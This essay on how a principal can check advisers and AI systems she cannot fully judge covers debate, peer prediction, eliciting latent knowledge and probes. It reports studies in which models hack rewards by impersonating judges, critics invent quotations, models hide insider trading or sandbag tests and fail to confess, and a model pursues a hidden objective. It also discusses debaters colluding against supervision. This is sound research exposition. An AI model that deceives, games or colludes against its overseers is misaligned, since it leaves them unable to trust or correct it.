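This hardly matters for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. A person who knows a little Lean can read the formal statement in a minute. Names can still mislead, because some results in the proof are labelled with the names of famous theorems but are restricted versions that cover only what the proof needs. The labels do not affect the final statement, but the project's own documentation warns against citing these results as the general theorems.

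The statement of the classification is harder to read because it refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, the largest of which has about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup> elements. If the definition of one family were too broad, Lean could accept a proof of a theorem that was weaker than mathematicians thought. Only someone who understands the groups can rule this out, but they have far less to read than the whole proof.

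The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus signs make no difference, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A principal who wanted VP ≠ VNP proved but did not know this might ask for a proof that the permanent is hard in every number system, which is false. The proof of VP ≠ VNP needs a different formula for these systems. According to the same article, Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper, so it would not catch a missing condition or an altered definition.

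Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine such mismatches. They distinguish two tasks that people easily confuse. An AI system can look for any proof that Lean accepts of a theorem already stated in Lean, or it can translate a written text into Lean faithfully, including the argument. Success at the first task does not show whether the written proof is right, because the system may have quietly changed the argument to get it accepted. They show that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

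Despite a mismatch of this kind, the theorem holds if the formal statement is right, even if the written argument is wrong. But someone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be reading an argument that nobody has checked.

The same paper proves that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, because this is even harder than telling whether a program will stop. The result applies to all possible texts taken together, and a mathematician can often clear up a particular ambiguity by asking the author. But if the author is the agent, the principal has to rely on the agent again for the answer.

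Suppose the principal asks for a program that sorts lists, along with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list every time would meet this requirement. She should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. For larger programs, writing down everything that matters can be as much work as writing the program, and a non-expert may not know what to include. A novice might ask only that the code run correctly, and not think about whether others can modify it.

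The search for the seeds shows how much the wording of a question can matter. People who asked which sentence the NSA had used were looking for something that did not exist. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee who gave Claude the problem did not mention the theory that the NSA had used a sentence.

### Can she test a forecaster?

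Much advice has no certificate. If an adviser says there is a 30% chance of a recession next year, nothing that happens next year can prove him wrong. The principal can only look at his record over many forecasts, and a test that a fraud cannot pass is surprisingly hard to design.

One natural test of a forecaster is calibration, which means that it rains on about 70% of the days when he gives a 70% chance of rain. Someone who always says 50% will pass in a place where it rains on half of all days, although his forecasts are useless, but he would fail elsewhere. But in 1998 the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run wherever he is.

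He does it by watching his own record. Suppose it has rained too often on the days when he said 40% and too seldom on the days when he said 50%. He then picks between 40% and 50% at random. Rain would improve his record if he said 50% and worsen it if he said 40%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right odds, neither error grows on average. He has to randomise because, under any fixed rule, it could happen to rain on every day he said less than 50% and on no others.

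A stricter test does not solve the problem. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni considered every test that compares daily forecasts with what happened over a fixed number of days. His only requirement was that someone who knows the true probabilities passes with a high probability, say 95%, whatever those probabilities are. He proved that an ignorant forecaster can then also pass with 95% probability, whatever the weather does.

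The proof treats the test as a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and nature tries to make him fail. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, he could repeat them and pass 95% of the time, because the test passes true experts at that rate. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the order of moves makes no difference in such a game as long as both sides can randomise. So the forecaster must have a randomised strategy that passes 95% of the time even if he knows nothing about nature's choice.

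Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in 2008 to tests with no fixed end. Their result covers any test that relies only on what a forecaster has predicted so far when it fails him. There are tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass, but they have to use his predictions about what would follow events that have not yet happened. To use one, the principal would have to collect from him in advance a theory covering every possible course of events, instead of one forecast a day.

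These theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test and has unlimited computing power, and that the principal rules nothing out about how the world works. Relaxing the last assumption helps a great deal. Suppose she knows that someone will toss the same coin 1,000 times, and the expert must say beforehand how often it will land heads. If she accepts any answer within five percentage points of the result, a true expert passes more than 99% of the time, and someone who names a percentage at random passes at most about one time in ten. Sandroni's theorem does not apply, because this test would be unfair to an expert who truthfully said that the coin had been picked at random. The principal can accept this unfairness only because she already knows something about the process.

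Limits on computing power can also expose a fraud. Lance Fortnow and Vohra showed in 2009 that there are quick tests an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass unless he can solve very hard computational problems. Suppose he has to forecast a series of digits. The early digits give the product of two large primes, and the later ones may or may not give the smaller prime. He fails only if that prime appears and he had given it less than a 1% chance. A true expert rarely fails, because events to which he correctly gives less than a 1% chance rarely happen. An ignorant forecaster has to give the right prime at least a 1% chance in case it appears, so he has to find it. The test is less helpful against a far more intelligent agent, because one that could factor the number would pass while knowing nothing about the process that produced the digits.

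The principal may do better to make ignorance unprofitable than to detect it. Suppose she thinks that rain tomorrow is as likely as not. She offers an expert this payment, in dollars:

100 × (0.25 − e²) − 5

Here e is the difference between his forecast, as a fraction, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. An expert who knows that the chance of rain is 80% will say so, because that gives him the highest average payment, $4. Someone who knows no more than she does can do no better than say 50%, which loses him $5 for certain, so he will decline the offer. She can also compare him with a rival forecaster, if she has one.

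This scheme also turns away an expert who knows that the chance is exactly 50%, but his forecast would not have changed what she does. If she instead offered a contract that every true expert would accept, whatever he knows, then an ignorant expert who judges a contract by its worst case would accept it too, as Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2007. He would accept it for much the same reason that he can pass Sandroni's tests.

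The expert must also be able to pay. If he forecasts an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, he owes her $44. If limited liability protects him from such losses, as it protected the manager who could not be fined, the offer attracts people who know nothing. And the principal can pay only for forecasts of events she has thought of.

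## Can rival advisers make up for what the principal cannot judge?

An ignorant forecaster who can pass a test alone will find it harder to pass one that compares him with an informed forecaster. In 2008 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved that a principal can find out which of two forecasters is informed, even if she knows nothing about what they are forecasting. She multiplies together the probabilities each one gave to what actually happened and compares the two products. Suppose one forecasts an 80% chance of rain every day for 20 days, the other always forecasts 50%, and it rains on 16 of those days. The first forecaster's product is about 47 times as large. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, the chance that his rival's product ever becomes 20 times as large as his is at most 5%, whatever the rival forecasts. The rival can avoid falling behind only by giving nearly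 the same forecasts on nearly every day, in which case it hardly matters which of them she believes.

Comparing two forecasters takes a long series of outcomes, and one will come out ahead even if both are ignorant. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what a novice can do when two experts disagree. She can rarely judge their arguments directly, but she can notice whether one expert answers the other's objections, ask what other experts think, and look into both experts' credentials, biases and track records. Goldman thought track records might be her best evidence, because someone who cannot predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens. He also warned that agreement among many experts means little if they are all repeating one person's opinion.

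### Opposed interests

Rivals can also help by bringing facts to light. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies advisers who can prove what they say. If the principal reasons well and knows what the advisers want, she may need only one, because he will disclose everything if he expects her to assume the worst about whatever he withholds (unravelling). If she is naive, even several advisers may not be enough unless their interests are sufficiently opposed.

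Suppose a court sets damages by taking at face value whatever documents it sees, and the full set supports a payment of 60. If the documents produced support 80, the defendant gains by producing the rest, and if they support 40, the claimant does. The judge doesn't have to suspect that anything is missing or know which documents exist, so rivalry can correct the mistake even for a principal who has never thought of the decisive fact. But each side needs access to all the documents, and every possible mistake has to hurt one of them.

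Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, tested a milder form of rivalry with 173 participants. She used the game in which a sender may show or hide a number from 1 to 5, but in some sessions two senders competed for the guesser's preference, and the preferred sender was more likely to be paid. Competition raised the share of senders who showed a 2 from 25% to 41%, and a 3 from 71% to 85%. Guessers remained just as naive about hidden numbers, but they earned more because senders hid fewer numbers.

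### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed deliberately giving two AI systems opposed interests. Each system answers a question, and then the two take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, and one's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

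For example, suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought about passports, but she didn't need to, because Alice had a reason to mention them.

A debate can also turn a claim far too large to check into one that is easy to check. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 prime numbers up to a million, when there are 78,498.

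1. The judge asks Alice for the number of primes in each half of the range. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960. Alice's figures have to add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong.
2. Bob points to a half with a wrong figure. Alice splits that half in two and gives new figures.
3. After at most 20 splits, a single number is left. Alice is now committed to a false claim about it, such as that 999,999 is prime. The judge sees that it is divisible by 3, and Bob wins.

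If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no wrong figure to point to. The judge has to do only a few additions and check one number, and doubling the range adds just one more split.

Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE. Interactive proofs cover the same class with a single agent, but debate does not require the judge to toss secret coins. She may not have to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses one method in which one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation and the other, Bob, points to a step he says is wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits: 20 to learn where Bob is pointing and three to check that step.

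These results assume that Bob can always find the error. In the original theorem, the honest side might need an impossibly long computation to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent who does far more. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge.

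### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution to it.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing about a number that is the product of two secret 500-digit primes. A quick test shows them both that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 10 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these 10 statements is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. If he challenges one at random, it will probably be a true one, which Alice can defend, and she will win.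 In this case the judge could run the quick test herself, but most disputes have no such shortcut.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice still divides the claim into parts, but Bob only says how probable each part is and how the parts are related. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. At the end, a person judges a small claim. Alice gains if Bob was wrong in the direction Alice named and loses if Bob was wrong in the other.

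In the example, Bob says that exactly one of the 10 statements is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice calls 90% too low for one of them, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. She can't do better without knowing where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and Irving's team prove that Bob can always find probabilities this good with little more effort than Alice, as long as she divides each claim into only a few parts at a time.

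The new rules can also make an honest Alice lose. If her argument is delicate, Bob can cast doubt on the conclusion by slightly lowering the probability of each part. The theorem therefore requires a stable argument, meaning that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority survives unless at least 10 of the 40 are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most 1%, the chance that 10 or more are wrong is at most 4%, however the errors are related, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 40 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 40.

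A true claim fails in the debate if Alice has no stable argument for it. This is safe but may be unhelpful. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's blog post about the method, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is always safe, but the original problem was to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones. A computer can check the 40-step proof if someone writes it in Lean, but it can't check a long chain of informal reasoning this way.

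### What happens with real judges

Debate's early successes came when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without help. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges who could see the same material as the debaters. This second result is more relevant to a principal who can get the facts but has trouble understanding them.

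*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that hid nothing from its participants. They chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or heard from a single copy arguing for one statement, and chose again. About half had started with a false general belief about the subject.

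| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Debate, one judge | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, majority vote of several judges | 43% | 63% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

Debate helped where a single adviser did not, but the judges in the debate group had started below chance, and being right 58% of the time is only slightly better than guessing. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement. With AI judges, the results depended on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

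Debaters can also win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. These manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers used only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure applies to deliberate manipulation, not ordinary debate. The study was too small to establish the effect of each trick separately.

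Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker judge, using five pairs of a stronger and a weaker model on programming and logic problems. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged the solution. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable benefit.

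Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions make sense, because a principal gains nothing from a critic who knows no more than she does or whose claims she cannot judge.

#### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When the model worked alone, it soon learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise its own solutions in a separate role, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Accuracy reached 77.3% with training on the correct answers, which the principal would not have for a harder task.

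The benefit depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer texts. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the other side had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues expect such exploitation to be the default result of debate training. The word limit prevents it but leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

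#### How oversight changes with the gap

In 2025 Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight succeeds, depending on the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system. They gave both sides Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 10 points out of 11. When the AI system had a lead of that size, oversight succeeded in 52% of debates but in only 9–14% of cases in three other games, which involved finding a liar, finding a backdoor in a program and controlling a war game. All these rates fell as the supervised systems became stronger.

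Developers might narrow the gap by having each trusted system supervise one slightly stronger than itself. But if each step is 90% reliable and failures are independent, a chain of ten steps would work only about 35% of the time. The ratings also come from simple games, so they are better evidence that a larger gap weakens oversight than of how often oversight would fail in practice. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

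### Scoring advisers by one another's answers

A principal who cannot judge her advisers' answers can still compare them. In peer prediction, she pays each adviser according to how well his answer predicts someone else's. Suppose two reviewers read many papers, half of which are good, and each reviewer privately judges a paper correctly 80% of the time. If both are honest, they agree on 68% of papers (0.8² + 0.2²). If one is honest and the other reports the opposite of his opinion on every paper, they agree on 32%.

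Paying reviewers only for agreement fails, because two who always say "good" agree every time. The principal can correct for this by taking how often the reviewers agree on the same paper and subtracting how often one's verdict on a paper matches the other's verdict on a different paper. Honest reviewers then score 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18, and two who always say "good" score 1 − 1 = 0. But if half the papers are long and both reviewers call only those papers good, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than they would get for honesty. The method can therefore reward reviewers for basing their verdicts on the same feature of the papers, even if that feature has nothing to do with quality.

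In 2026, Qiu and colleagues applied peer prediction to language models, scoring each model's answers by how well they helped to predict other models' answers. Training with this score as the reward restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost when it was trained to be deceptive, even though a model about 60 times smaller computed the score. The result is encouraging for questions that several models can answer. But if only one adviser has thought of something, the others' answers will not confirm it, so that adviser may get little reward for mentioning it.

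### Raising what she has never thought of

Ordinary rivals may have no reason to tell the principal what she is missing. Suppose two sellers both offer the product of quality 2 and version a from Li and Schipper's experiment, and the buyer has never thought of versions. She buys two units from one of them at random, so each earns $4 on average. If one seller tells her about versions, she buys only one unit, so he earns at most $4 and gains nothing by telling her. But if his product is version b, he gains by telling her, because she then buys two units from him for certain and he earns $8.

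Debate is better in this respect because anything that hurts Alice helps Bob. But a debater gains by raising a point only if it bears on the question the judge must decide. If the investor asks which single asset earns most on average, B is the right answer, and neither debater gains by explaining exchange rates. She should ask more broadly what to do with her savings. It also matters whether the debaters can choose their answers. If Alice must argue for a trip to Alaska and Bob for one to Bali, and a storm is about to close every airport, neither gains by mentioning the storm. If they can choose, Bob can say "stay at home" and win.

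The rival also has to know what the agent is leaving out. A copy of the same model is therefore a natural choice, and the theorem about prover-estimator debate allows Bob, the estimator, to draw on the abilities of Alice, the prover. A weaker rival may be easier to trust but may not notice the omission.

Finally, the judge has to follow the point. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field she has never studied. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a certain functor and that left adjoints are unique, and the dispute narrows to whether it follows that the free functor is unique. She can see that it does without knowing what any of these terms mean. But Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people routinely reason with concepts they cannot reduce to such mechanical steps, and that a debater might be unable to convince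 the judge that an unfamiliar way of reasoning is sound.

Often the principal needs to understand only a consequence. The eleventh-century householder can understand "this machine contains a poison that could leak" without understanding refrigeration. He still has to find out whether it is true. The critics in Kenton's training experiment had an incentive to raise false alarms as well as real ones. If the householder rejected every machine that drew an alarming objection, he would go without cooling. True statements can mislead him too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debate may establish the right claim while steering how the judge interprets the evidence.

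### Collusion and shared blind spots

Two advisers in a debate cannot both gain by agreeing to keep the principal ignorant, because their rewards add up to a fixed amount. Irving and colleagues consider an exception in which one system hacks the software so that both win forever, but they reply that the other could win by reporting the attempt. This reply works if the systems care only about winning. If both want less human supervision, for example, they may prefer to let each other's lies pass.

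Yudkowsky has argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, and would then behave like a single agent even if people tried to play them off against each other. In 2022, the engineer Eric Drexler replied to such worries that developers can make collusion difficult by using many systems with different training and goals, and by limiting what they remember and say to one another. One defector is enough to expose the rest. If each of ten advisers would keep a secret with probability 90%, independently of the others, the secret would survive only 35% of the time. Drexler's reply is much weaker for ten copies of one model, because they do not decide independently, and if one keeps the secret, the others probably will too.

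Advisers can also fail together without colluding. Suppose each of three advisers has a 10% chance of overlooking a danger. All three miss it one time in 1,000 if their oversights are independent, but one time in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot. Debate cannot detect a shared oversight, because neither side can object to something that neither has noticed. A similar weakness affects the known way of making arguments stable, which combines several independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a blog post by someone outside the field, stresses that the debate cannot verify that the evidence is independent.

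Using different models helps somewhat. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates they had read. In panels of different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be due to chance. Outnumbered judges in the panels of copies gave up right answers 17% of the time and wrong answers 9% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong answers 28% of the time.

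Even models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing, so they may all miss a danger that nobody has written about. A far more intelligent agent might discover such a danger, but if it said nothing, a rival would need similar abilities to reveal what it had left out.

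## Can the principal find out what the agent knows, or learn its concepts?

The principal can find out what a human adviser knows only from what he says and does, but the developer of an AI system can also record every number it computes on the way to an answer. So the principal may not need a rival to tell her what the agent has left out. She could try to have the system trained to report what it knows, or study its internal workings and learn its concepts herself.

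### The diamond on the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but the vault's machinery is too complicated for her to operate, so an AI system called the SmartVault does it for her. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the camera would show after a given sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to her.

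She cannot follow most of these sequences. One might stop a burglar, and another might let him swap the diamond for a perfect fake. The video looks the same in both cases, so she approves of both. But predicting the video required calculating the effects of the swap, so the predictor's calculations must somehow reflect the theft. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, and the problem of getting the system to report it is known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

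The owner could install more cameras, but a clever enough system may fool those too. She would do better to ask, "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the honest answer is no, she can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works. She knows what to ask here, but getting a true answer is difficult.

A developer could train an extra component, the reporter, to read the predictor's calculations and answer questions about them. The training examples have to be simple cases in which people are sure what happened, and two very different reporters would do equally well on them. One is a direct translator, which puts what the predictor knows into human terms. The other is a human simulator, which answers with whatever a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

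| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the burglar | Yes | Yes |
| The burglar takes the diamond in plain view | No | No |
| The burglar leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes |

Only the first two cases can appear in training, because people would get the third wrong. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator even has an advantage, since it reproduces their mistakes.

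### Attempts to train an honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" tries to describe a plausible case in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The case need not be likely, because they want a method that will still work for systems far more capable than today's.

In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool other people. He knows what he did, so he can label cases that an observer would get wrong. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives wrong answers in training. But a reporter can still give correct answers in training by imitating a very thorough observer who checks all 100. It will mislead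 the owner only when the system uses a trick that people don't know about, such as corrupting the computer's memory through some undiscovered property of transistors.

AI assistants could first teach people more about transistors and everything else. Christiano and colleagues grant that such assistants might be perfectly honest, but worry that working out explanations people can follow may cost much more than acquiring knowledge by training a large network on data. For instance, developers might train a program that predicts how proteins fold long before they could afford to train one that explains why. The reporter could then imitate the best-informed person the developer's budget allows, and the system would still know things that person does not.

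Other proposals examine how the reporter works as well as its answers. A human simulator needs a model of how people think, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. A developer could therefore penalise complicated reporters. This works if the dictionary is short. But the predictor may represent the world in terms of atoms, or in concepts people have no words for, and the rules for translating these into "diamond" and "room" could be very long. The dictionary may also get longer as predictors grow, while a model of a person stays the same size.

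Penalising slow reporters can still favour a dishonest one. The penalty is meant to favour a direct translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, over a human simulator, which seems to have to wait for the whole video. But if a burglar rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, and only later takes the diamond, the predictor can compute what the owner will believe before it computes what is true. A reporter that answers as soon as either result is available is then faster than an honest one, and it tells the owner that the diamond is safe.

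The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, also held a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describe a proposal based on pairs of possible worlds. In one world the diamond is safe. In the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera, so the video is identical. A human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, so the developer could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward if it based its answers on an irrelevant difference between the worlds, such as the temperature in the vault.

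The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces a later approach, which looks at why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond. Normally it expects this because the diamond was there and nobody took it. If it makes the same prediction for a different reason, the developer can treat this as a warning. The owner would not have to know what kind of trick to look for. But a new and harmless way of protecting the diamond could trigger the same warning, and stating the reasons for a large network's predictions precisely enough to compare them is an unsolved problem.

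Christiano and colleagues argue that good answers to questions people can check do not guarantee good answers to the rest. None of these counterexamples shows that a real system would become a human simulator, and they think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would be honest.

### Knowing everything the agent knows

Even a perfectly honest reporter may not be enough. Suppose a plan keeps the diamond safe by filling the vault with a gas that will slowly poison the neighbours. If the owner has never thought of this risk, she will ask only about the diamond, get true answers and approve the plan.

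In 2019 Christiano proposed a stronger standard called universality. It applies to an overseer, which might be a person with AI assistants or the judge and debaters in a debate. Roughly, the overseer is universal if its beliefs reflect everything the agent knows that bears on the decision. The principal then only needs to ask it how good a plan would be. An overseer that knows about the gas will rate the plan lower, even if nobody has asked about gas or neighbours.

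The principal can also use the overseer's estimates to train the agent. Suppose the agent always picks the plan with the higher estimate, and it picks plan A over plan B. If she trusts the overseer's judgement more than the agent's or her own, she should expect A to be better.

To make this precise, Christiano has to say what an agent knows. Asking the agent is not enough, because it may be hiding something, so he considers every reasonable way of inferring its beliefs. For example, someone might conclude from a chess program's moves that it believes a particular line wins for Black. The overseer's own beliefs have to be at least as good as any that someone could reasonably attribute to the agent.

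He then defines "at least as well" by what the principal would believe if she could see both sets of beliefs. Let E be her own expectation, E₁ the overseer's and Φ any simple piece of information about what the overseer and the agent believe. For every quantity X, she should have

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

Suppose she learns that the overseer puts the chance of poisoning at 10% and the agent puts it at 60%. If the overseer is universal, her own estimate should be 10%, because the overseer has already taken into account whatever led the agent to a different estimate. If she leans towards 60% instead, she suspects the agent knows something the overseer has missed, and the overseer is not universal.

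A simpler safeguard would be to reject every plan she does not understand. As with obscure programs, she would then lose any plan that works only for reasons that are very hard to discover. Christiano adds that the rule is difficult to apply, because she understands some consequences of any plan but not others, and she can't tell from the plan alone whether the ones she doesn't understand matter.

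The standard has two gaps. It requires only that the principal trust the overseer, and she might trust one that a clever but false argument has misled. It also covers what the agent knows now, not everything it will do. An agent might behave well until someone factors a particular enormous number, and then act against her. Asking what the agent currently believes about its plans would not reveal this, because it has no such plan yet.

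It is also unclear how much an agent can know without having put it into words. Suppose it predicts events in a room with two people by simulating every atom. In some sense it has all the information about whether they are happy, but a universal overseer would have to work this out from the positions of atoms. The SmartVault poses the same difficulty, and two years after proposing universality, Christiano and colleagues concluded that debate and similar methods would not overcome it in the worst case, even if everything else about them worked. Universality therefore describes what a principal would need from an overseer, but nobody has shown how to build such an overseer.

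### How well developers can question and read today's models

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower task of finding specific information that a model contains but that is missing from its answers. Many use a probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a model to compute a score, such as how likely a statement is to be true.

In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues tested probes on models they had trained to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The models still represented the right answers internally. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy between the truthful and untruthful settings, but only 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. That drop matters because a principal can train a probe only on questions she can answer, and she wants to use it on questions she can't.

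In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, in situations where it hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. When they set the probe to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. But if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, then out of 100,000 answers the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag 999 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. The researchers did not think the probes were reliable enough to be a robust defence.

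A developer can also train a model to report its own misconduct. In December 2025, OpenAI described a version of GPT-5 that writes a "confession" after its answer, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and saying whether it broke any. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, so admitting to cheating does not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases in which the model behaved well, so if it misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misconduct.

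According to OpenAI, most missed confessions happened because the model did not realise it had done anything wrong, and rewarding honesty cannot fix that. Another AI system judged whether each confession was honest, so the usual difficulties with weak judges also apply.

Models are less reliable when they describe their own reasoning. In another 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Later that year Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, added the pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at best.

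In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues took a more direct approach by training a language model to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it in English, much like the reporter in the SmartVault. It could often reveal a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. But its answers can be wrong, and someone who does not know the secret has no easy way to tell.

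A 2025 experiment came closer to the position of a principal who does not know what to ask. Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of doing whatever the reward models used in training supposedly rewarded, including odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model without telling them what to look for. The three teams that could inspect its internal workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

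This is encouraging, because access to the model helped people discover something they had not thought of. But the result also makes the method look more effective than it is. The training data included documents describing the reward models' supposed habits, so the teams could find the objective partly by searching the text. There would be no such documents to search if an agent had worked out a new idea itself.

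All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. A more lasting limitation, shared with the taxi and repair-shop studies, is that the researchers could calculate error rates only because they already knew the secret, the lie or the hint.

### Chess ideas that people had not played

If the agent's knowledge does not fit human terms, an honest reporter may have no good way to express it, and the principal would then have to learn new concepts. Researchers have tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

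Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that were missing from human chess but that people could learn. They began with positions in which the program rated one line of play clearly above another, and recorded the numbers inside its network along both lines. They then searched for a weighted sum of a few of these numbers that stayed higher along the better line. Each such sum was a candidate concept. It had no name, but the researchers could find positions in which it was especially prominent.

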